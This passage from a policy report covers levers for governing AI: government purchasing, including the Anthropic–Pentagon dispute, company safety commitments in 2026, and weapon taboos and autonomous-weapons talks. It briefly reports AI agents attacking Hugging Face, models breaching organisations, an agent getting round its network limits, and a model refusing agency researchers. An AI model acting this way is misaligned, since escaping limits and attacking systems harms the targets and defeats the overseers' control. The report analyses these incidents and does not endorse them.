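Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, so they can ask for safer products without passing a law. An agency writes a requirement into its contracts, and suppliers that want the business meet it. They may then build everything to the same standard, because maintaining two versions of a product costs more than maintaining one. Having paid for the change, they also have a reason to want their competitors to face the same requirement. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim of compliance can owe three times the government's loss, which gives suppliers some reason to comply even when there are few inspectors.

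The more profit a supplier makes from government contracts, the more it will spend to keep them. A company that makes $1 billion a year in profit, 10% of it from government contracts, would spend up to $100 million a year to keep those contracts. If the government's share were 1%, the company would spend no more than $10 million.

A software company can also avoid changing its main product by making a special version for one customer, which costs relatively little. Anthropic already offers a separate model, Claude Gov, for national security work. A rule about how a model behaves might therefore affect only the government's version, while rules about the company itself, such as how it guards its model weights or whether it admits outside auditors, would protect everyone.

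### Airbags and energy-saving computers

General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then dropped the option because few people wanted it. In 1985 Ford supplied 5,000 Tempo saloons with driver's airbags to the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. The order was less than 0.05% of the roughly 11 million cars Americans bought that year. It was useful mainly as a trial, since it put airbags into ordinary traffic and gave Ford experience fitting them. Chrysler began making driver's airbags standard in 1988.

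The order probably had much less effect than regulation. In July 1984 the Transportation Department had already required carmakers to phase in automatic crash protection from the 1987 model year. Many chose automatic seat belts at first, and airbags reached every new car only after a 1991 law required them.

The computer order had a larger market behind it. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency created the Energy Star label for computers that used 30 watts or less when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton gave agencies 180 days to start buying only computers, monitors and printers that met the standard. By the end of the decade most new office equipment met it.

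But several large manufacturers had joined the programme before the order, and chipmakers had already developed the power-saving features for laptops. Meeting the standard was therefore cheap, and many companies might have done it anyway. The energy savings were also smaller than one would expect from the sales figures, because users or network software often kept the machines out of sleep mode all night. In both cases the government sped up the adoption of a technology that engineers had already developed, which is easier than getting suppliers to invent one.

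### How much AI governments buy

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon has produced the best public figures on what a frontier developer earns from government. In March 2026 the company's head of public sector business told a court that he had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public sector customers that year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He expected to lose more than $150 million of that immediately from Pentagon work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports from the company's share prospectus that its total revenue for the year to September was about $35 billion.

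| Company | Government revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all public customers, at its February sales rate | $0.5 billion | $14 billion | 3.6% |
| Anthropic, all public customers, year to September | $0.5 billion | $35 billion | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, Pentagon only, year to September | $0.15 billion | $35 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, if it earned its whole Pentagon contract in one year | $0.2 billion | $40 billion | 0.5% |
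| Palantir, 2025 | $2.4 billion | $4.5 billion | 54% |

The Anthropic figures are the company's own forecasts, and it wanted to show a court how much it stood to lose. OpenAI's total is four times its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and leaves out any other government customers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, is an example of real dependence on government revenue. Its government share comes from TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*.

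Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%. At that margin, $500 million of annual public sales would produce $55 million in operating profit, about the most a purely profit-seeking company would pay each year to keep them. Private customers have more influence. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the five largest provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or an average of 5% each.

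Government's share could rise. The potential value of federal AI contracts has grown from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. These figures are the most the government could spend under the contracts, not what it has spent, and much of the money goes to consultants and other technical services. The spending is also heavily concentrated in defence (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*), so one department has most of the bargaining power.

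The Pentagon can also affect sales to other buyers. If it forbids its contractors to use a product, some of them may stop using that product altogether. Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon.

A government purchasing rule can start within months, but the next administration can drop it as quickly, and successive administrations have used purchasing for different ends. The Biden administration issued guidance on responsible AI purchasing in October 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it six months later. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The House's 2026 defence bill would set up a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, including those that arise in procurement. It would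 also stop contractors from training commercial models on government data, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other American companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks. In negotiations that winter, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

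After the talks failed, President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label normally applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Fortune (2026) reported that defence contractors had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in Pentagon work. The federal personnel office took Claude off its list of AI tools within days and added products from xAI and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

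Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Harris and Cho describe the results in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

| | Military procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful and permanently blocked | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
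| Main reason | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | The Pentagon's fears about reliability were reasonable |
| Effect | Hegseth can't bar contractors from all business with Anthropic | The Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems and supply chain |

The judges read the two laws differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive but held that the 2018 act didn't require one. The Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused questions from some researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government had dropped its claim that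 the company could alter Claude Gov after delivery.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). These restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, so the sides still disagree publicly about what the dispute is about.

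The exclusion has not visibly slowed Anthropic, though the company might have grown faster without the dispute. Its annual sales rate rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after the president's order. But Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about working with it, and that one partner's switch to a rival had cost it more than $100 million in expected revenue.

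The Pentagon has a serious argument. Elected governments, not their suppliers, normally decide how a country fights, and a model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. A department that can't accept a supplier's terms is free to buy elsewhere, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies for classified systems. The designation went further and restricted what contractors could use.

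Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the ruling would discourage safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that no developer could promise to build AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. Their fear is plausible for companies that want defence work, though Anthropic kept its two limits. The ruling might also help a government that wanted more safeguards. If a model's unreliability is sufficient reason to exclude its developer, a future defence secretary could exclude a company whose agents keep escaping from their tests.

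### What the companies did in 2026

Over the same months, the leading developers became more willing to accept outside control. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies also supported California's laws on outside audits.

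On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed two weeks after implying that the industry didn't need to slow down, which suggests that the accord required little of companies that disagreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

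By contrast, Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that favours safeguards. Lobbying costs each company less. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in a year, according to Bloomberg Government, but the total doesn't separate lobbying for regulation from lobbying against it.

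### Which explanation fits the dates

| Date in 2026 | Outside event | Company action |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 18 August | | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks |
| 9 September | A Senate inquiry into OpenAI opens that week | OpenAI calls for mandatory rules |
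| 12 September | | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 20–25 September | Another OpenAI agent gets round its network limits | OpenAI pauses more training |
| 29 September | | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 1 October | Senators announce a bill on hacking by AI agents | |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | |

Rogue agents are the best explanation for the pauses. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI quickly stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, at considerable cost to itself. Elections and state laws don't explain why it halted particular training runs.

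The incidents explain the companies' political positions less well, because the positions are older. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023. A year later his company opposed a California safety bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The events of July may have made both companies' positions more urgent and specific, but they didn't create the wish for national rules.

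State laws help explain why companies want those rules to be national. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. One federal standard would be easier to follow than several state ones, and might be weaker. But that motive had been growing for a year, so it can't explain the burst of announcements in September.

The election results came too late to have caused any of the steps companies have taken so far. Companies may still have acted on the results they expected, since they could read polls and had been funding campaigns since 2025. Lau and colleagues note that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The results are more likely to affect what the companies accept next year.

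Staff pressure is much harder to date. An Anthropic researcher resigned in the week before Amodei's essay and warned that AI could kill everyone. Amodei had worried publicly about such risks for years, and he and his staff were reacting to the same incidents, so the resignation can't show that employees changed his mind.

Fear of lawsuits has the same problem. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Within a few weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI faced a possible lawsuit and a Senate inquiry, and had a reason to fix its systems. These motives are as hard to separate as DuPont's were when it turned against CFCs.

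Large companies might also want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If audits and security cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.14% of its revenue on them, and a start-up with $500 million in sales would spend 10%. But this advantage existed before July, so it doesn't explain the timing either. Anthropic seems more worried about rivals its own size. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

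Purchasing played no visible part in these changes, and the one large attempt to use it worked against safeguards. An agency could still require its contractors to use the accord's external auditor, which would make a voluntary promise enforceable for any signatory that wanted the work. Congress may provide a harder test of what the companies want. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is adding to the FRONTIER Act disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus describes that kind of development as essential to the company's business.

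## Cultivating taboos around weapons and technologies

Liability and government purchasing change what a company gains by being careful, while a taboo keeps people from weighing the gain at all. Other kinds of restraint can look like a taboo from outside. A state may obey a rule only because it fears the penalty, or leave a weapon unused because the enemy would retaliate in kind.

Suppose a weapon would bring a state an advantage of *V*, while using it would cost *R* in expected retaliation and *D* in damage to the state's reputation. A state that only weighs costs and benefits will use the weapon if

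*V* > *R* + *D*

so a desperate war or a defenceless enemy can change its decision. Under a taboo, officials never get as far as estimating *V*. The best evidence of a taboo is therefore a government that left a useful weapon unused against an enemy that could not retaliate.

### How a norm spreads

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. Campaigners first persuade some governments that a practice is wrong. Once enough governments agree, many others adopt the norm within a few years, often more to protect their standing than because the argument convinced them. Finally, people follow the norm out of habit and stop debating it.

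Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely came before a third of all states had adopted the norm, which today is about 65 states. These must include the states whose support the norm needs to achieve its purpose, such as landmine producers for a ban on landmines. The theory draws mostly on norms that succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often campaigns fail.

### Five taboos and how they formed

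| Norm | Starting point | Milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | American leaders do not seriously consider it in the Gulf War, 1991 | 46 |
| No chemical weapons | First large gas attack, 1915 | States sign a ban on possession, 1993 | 78 |
| No anti-personnel mines | Campaign begins, 1992 | States sign a ban, 1997 | 5 |
| No blinding lasers | Sweden and Switzerland raise the issue, 1986 | States adopt a ban, 1995 | 9 |
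| No cloned babies | Scientists announce Dolly the sheep, 1997 | European states sign a ban, 1998 | 1 |

The table exaggerates how much faster the later norms developed, because the nuclear row measures how long a habit took to form, while the other rows measure the time until an agreement was signed.

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues that deterrence can't explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, because no other country had them until 1949 and North Vietnam never did. American leaders did not set out to create a taboo against using them. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to destroy what he called the "tabu" on atomic weapons, and two years later President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them as one would use a bullet. Peace movements, non-nuclear governments at the UN and Soviet propagandists all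 worked against that view. They pointed to photographs from Hiroshima and to a 1954 American test that showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout.

Sceptics reply that nuclear weapons would have been little use in these wars. Guerrillas in a jungle make a poor target, and by 1991 accurate conventional bombs could destroy most of what American planners wanted to hit in Iraq. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a tradition, which governments keep because breaking it would harm their reputation and encourage others to use nuclear weapons too.

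Accident played an even larger part in the taboo on gas. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, about 1% of the soldiers who died, so the death toll does not explain why people came to see it as worse than artillery. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), attributes the taboo partly to the timing of the Hague ban, which was agreed in 1899, before any army had used gas shells. He also describes how American chemical companies and the army's gas service exaggerated the danger after the war to win tariffs and funding. Their campaign frightened the public and strengthened the case for a ban.

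Iraq used gas against Iran for much of the 1980s, and other governments did little about it. In 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians. Pictures from Halabja helped revive interest in a full ban, and by then negotiators could design one that inspectors could check. A norm can evidently survive serious violations, although this one did little to help the victims.

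The landmine campaign was much more deliberate. Six organisations started it in 1992, and surgeons and aid workers supplied evidence of what mines did to farmers and children. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also commissioned a military study, published in 1996, which found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war, and this gave defence ministries a reason to abandon them.

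The UN convention on conventional weapons decides by consensus, and in May 1996 its members could agree only to tighten the rules on mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a total ban. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield in January 1997, and 122 states signed the ban that December.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did, but they announced in 2025 that they would leave, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had convinced them that mines would be useful on their own borders. These governments still saw the ban as a policy they could reconsider, even after a decade or more of membership.

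Campaigners against blinding lasers could not point to a large group of victims. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC brought together eye specialists, psychologists and officers to describe what such weapons would do. In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised American laser programmes, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban shortly before the final talks. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up very little, because they kept lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable sensors.

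Human cloning became taboo within months of the surprise announcement that scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly. She was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so anyone trying the method on humans would have expected many failures. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within days of the announcement. UN talks on a treaty failed, however, because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, which 34 countries voted against.

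Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Hardly anyone had a strong reason to try, and a doctor who wanted to try would need egg donors, a clinic and colleagues willing to risk their careers. When a scientist broke a similar norm by editing the genes of embryos that became twin girls, born in 2018, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

Vivid harm helped in most of these cases, but the laser ban shows that campaigners can also succeed by convincingly describing future harm. Low usefulness comes closer to being a feature of all five cases. Only the nuclear norm restrains a weapon that major powers still consider decisive, and it allows them to keep that weapon.

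### Testing the nuclear taboo

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested in 2013 whether Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. Participants read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria. In the story, the American government was choosing between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers randomly varied each strike's chance of success.

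When both strikes had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance was only 45%, about half did. The difference suggests that roughly a third of Americans were averse to using nuclear weapons but set that aversion aside when the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed. About half still preferred the conventional strike when it was half as likely to succeed, though some of them may have been thinking about precedent rather than obeying a taboo.

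In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test, based on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In their scenario, Iran had sunk an American aircraft carrier and a ground war had stalled. Marching on Tehran would kill 20,000 American soldiers, while a nuclear strike on Mashhad would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and probably end the war. About 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the strike would instead kill two million civilians, support was only eight percentage points lower, at 48%.

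Later studies support the main finding but show that answers depend heavily on how the survey is worded. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) also found considerable willingness among people in Britain, France and Israel to use nuclear weapons. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the Iran experiment and found that Americans became less willing to bomb civilians when the survey led them to think about law and ethics. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that vivid details about the effects of a nuclear strike also lowered support.

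Another reply is that officials, not the public, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly (2018) read the records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the game gave them reasons to. Their reluctance is more telling because players know that nobody will die, and so could have been bolder than in a real crisis. But officials change with each government, and the surveys give little reason to expect voters to punish a president who broke the taboo and won.

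### Talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The coalition Stop Killer Robots has campaigned since 2013 for binding rules on them. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state can vote, has backed resolutions on these weapons four years in a row.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
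| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The first count comes from the United Nations, the next two from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the last from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The dip in 2025 mostly reflects attendance, since the full Assembly passed that year's resolution a month later by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

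More than 80% of UN members support the norm, so by headcount it passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point long ago. But the vote count has hardly changed in three years, and the states that matter most do not support the norm. In 2023 the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. In October 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained. According to Excélsior, a French analyst describes China's position as deliberately ambiguous, because China favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured".

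A country that has no such weapons also gives up little by voting for a resolution. The resolution doesn't commit anyone to anything, whereas the 122 states that signed the mine ban had to destroy their stocks.

The negotiations take place under the same convention that produced the laser ban. In September 2026, its expert group reached consensus on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

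The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, while campaigners and the ICRC asked for a treaty within one year.

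The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. A Brazilian ambassador said that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both the praise and the regret have merit, since the members had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but any one of the 128 can still block it in 2028.

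Some campaigners want to move the talks on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, which decides by majority. This would follow Canada's approach to landmines. A treaty without the main producers could still stigmatise the weapons, make banks and suppliers wary, and embarrass allies that use them. But mines were an old weapon that officers could be persuaded to do without, whereas autonomous weapons are becoming more useful as the talks continue. Armies in Ukraine want drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to the operator.

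### Human control in Washington and Beijing

Nuclear launch is the military decision over which it is easiest to demand human control. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by agreeing, because a government whose missiles can survive a first strike has time for a person to decide. The agreement also fits the existing taboo against using nuclear weapons.

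Even so, the promise has not led to agreement at the UN. In November 2025 the disarmament committee passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The vote does not prove that either country wants to automate a launch, because a government can believe in human control and still refuse to let the UN supervise it.

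Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", which would be far broader.

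The Chinese account, by contrast, describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement, and it concerns AI in general, with no specific promise about military operations. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the official Chinese readout in similarly general terms.

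The two accounts are compatible, and China may have preferred not to publicise a military commitment. But a norm needs words that both sides will repeat. After meeting Vladimir Putin the same day, the leaders jointly reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted that sentence in 1985, and anyone can hold their successors to it, which is not yet possible with the AI agreement.

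Bessent's wording is also weak, because a commander who switches on a weapon that then picks its own targets has been "involved". The wording would therefore allow most of what Stop Killer Robots wants to ban, though it might still rule out letting software start a war.

Trump has spoken both for and against regulating AI. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But in his speech at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Interfax-Ukraine reports. In September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump said the same weekend that America would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

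### The campaign against superintelligence

Some campaigners want a taboo on building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks.

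The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The poll suggests broad unease, but the institute was campaigning for a ban, and the 64% combines people who want to wait with people who never want the technology.

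The nuclear experiments give reason not to treat such a poll as evidence of a taboo. Researchers could run a similar test by telling one group only about the risks, a second that superintelligence would probably cure cancer, and a third that China was a year from building it. If support for a ban were much lower in the second and third groups than in the first, that would suggest most people were weighing risks and benefits, and that companies and governments could win them over by promising greater benefits.

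Building superintelligence still brings prestige within the AI industry. Meta named its AI division after it in 2025, whereas no reputable clinic ever advertised human cloning. The White House has made the word harder to stigmatise by using "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. A call to prohibit superintelligence sounds absurd if the term also covers a chatbot that drafts emails.

### What a taboo on AI could attach to

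The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1960s that "no gas" is a simpler rule than "some gas", because allowing any gas leaves room for argument about how much, where and against whom. Few acts involving AI are as easy to recognise as a mushroom cloud, a mine or a cloned child.

| Act | What an outsider could recognise | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Letting software launch nuclear weapons | Nothing until a launch | Command systems are secret |
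| Letting a weapon choose human targets | A strike, but often not who or what chose the target | Armies increasingly want such weapons |
| Using AI to make a germ weapon | The weapon, or an outbreak | Terrorists may not care about the norm |
| Training a superintelligence | A large data centre at work | Ordinary training looks the same |

Violations of a taboo on autonomous weapons are hard to identify because they consist of the absence of a human decision. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. The same drone may need a person's approval before a software update but not after it. The ICRC's proposal to ban weapons designed or used to target people directly avoids part of this problem. Investigators could examine a captured weapon's sensors and software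 for evidence that it was meant to target people, much as they can tell a blinding laser from a range finder.

Biological weapons are the easiest case because a taboo against them already exists. An AI company that refuses to help with them does not have to persuade anyone that they are wrong. Price found that landmine campaigners also built on an existing norm, the rule against harming civilians.

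Superintelligence is the hardest candidate for a taboo, because nobody can identify the point at which a training run becomes forbidden. Governments could set a compute threshold, but it would have no moral meaning to most people, and it would need technical revision every year, which would make it a regulation rather than a taboo.

### Forbidding a use or a capability

A ban on using a weapon is easier to agree on than a ban on possessing it, because states can keep the weapon in case others cheat. Violations also tend to be easy to see. The norm against using nuclear weapons has held for 81 years, while efforts to eliminate them have stalled. The latest review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The norm against gas weapons began as a ban on use in 1925, and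 negotiators needed another 68 years to extend it to possession.

A ban on use makes sense only if the world can survive a violation. The world survived Iraq's gas attacks and strengthened the norm against chemical weapons afterwards. If the campaigners against superintelligence are right that the first uncontrolled system could be fatal, nobody could strengthen the norm after a violation, so they have to seek a ban on developing the technology. Such a ban requires some way to see what developers are training. Public disgust can't provide that, though it might make employees more willing to report a secret project.

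A ban on a capability also sacrifices more when the technology is useful. The cloning talks broke down because a ban broad enough to satisfy some governments would have stopped medical research that others valued. The benefits at stake with general-purpose AI are much larger. People who consider something unthinkable also don't revise their opinion when the evidence changes, which is an advantage if the danger is real and a serious drawback if it is not.

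The laser ban suggests a narrower approach of forbidding a design purpose that few people want and leaving the rest of the technology alone. Governments and companies could treat it as unthinkable to build an AI system intended to resist being switched off, or to copy itself to computers its owners don't control. Such systems have little commercial value, and engineers would recognise an instruction to build one. But a taboo on what people intend to build does little to prevent behaviour they didn't intend. Nobody is known to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, for example.

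## How fast and how reliably each condition could change, and how the levers interact

Governments could start using all six levers in January 2027, but the effects would arrive years apart and some would not last. In the table, M marks an entry that people have measured or documented, E marks an estimate by named authors, and I marks an inference from the historical cases and the evidence on AI.

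| Lever | Who can act alone | Lead time in past cases | Lead time for AI | What reverses it | How people evade it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A government with power over key suppliers (M) | 4 years to the nuclear suppliers' first guidelines (M) | 4 days from announcement to legal force (M) | A new rule or generous licensing (M) | Smuggling, renting, making chips at home (M) | Good that they limit chips, weak that they limit AI (I) |
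| Scientific assessment | Scientists, or any group of governments (M) | 2 years to the first climate report (M) | 6–10 months to the first AI reports (M) | Members leave (M) | Governments ignore findings, companies withhold data (I) | Good that it builds agreement, weak that it changes policy (I) |
| Hardware checks | The United States for exported chips; elsewhere the host must consent (I) | 7–38 years from first talks to a treaty (M) | 1 year for location checks in a pending bill (M); 5.5–8 years for built-in checks, Aarne and colleagues (E) | One side suspends inspections (M) | Old, hidden or foreign-made chips (I) | Fair for simple checks, none against a determined state (I) |
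| Liability | One legislature or court (M) | 1 year from the *Exxon Valdez* to a new law, 19 to the final award (M) | 4 years from proposal to application of the European directive (M) | A cap, an immunity or a federal override (M) | Owning too little, or nothing in the country (I) | Fair for ordinary accidents, weak for catastrophes (I) |
| Purchasing | One government (M) | 180 days for the Energy Star order (M) | Months (I) | The next administration (M) | A special version for the government (M) | Fair for mature technology, weak for frontier models (I) |
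| Taboos | Nobody, though anyone can start a campaign (I) | 1 year for cloning, 78 for gas (M) | Unknown | A war or a new military need (M) | Vague definitions, violations that are hard to identify (I) | Fair for weapons of little use, very weak for AI (I) |

The past lead times have different starting points and end in different kinds of result, so they rank the levers only roughly.

### Fast decisions and slow effects

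BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export agency, announced its export rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It will affect Chinese AI more slowly, because data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026) and Chinese companies keep the chips they own.

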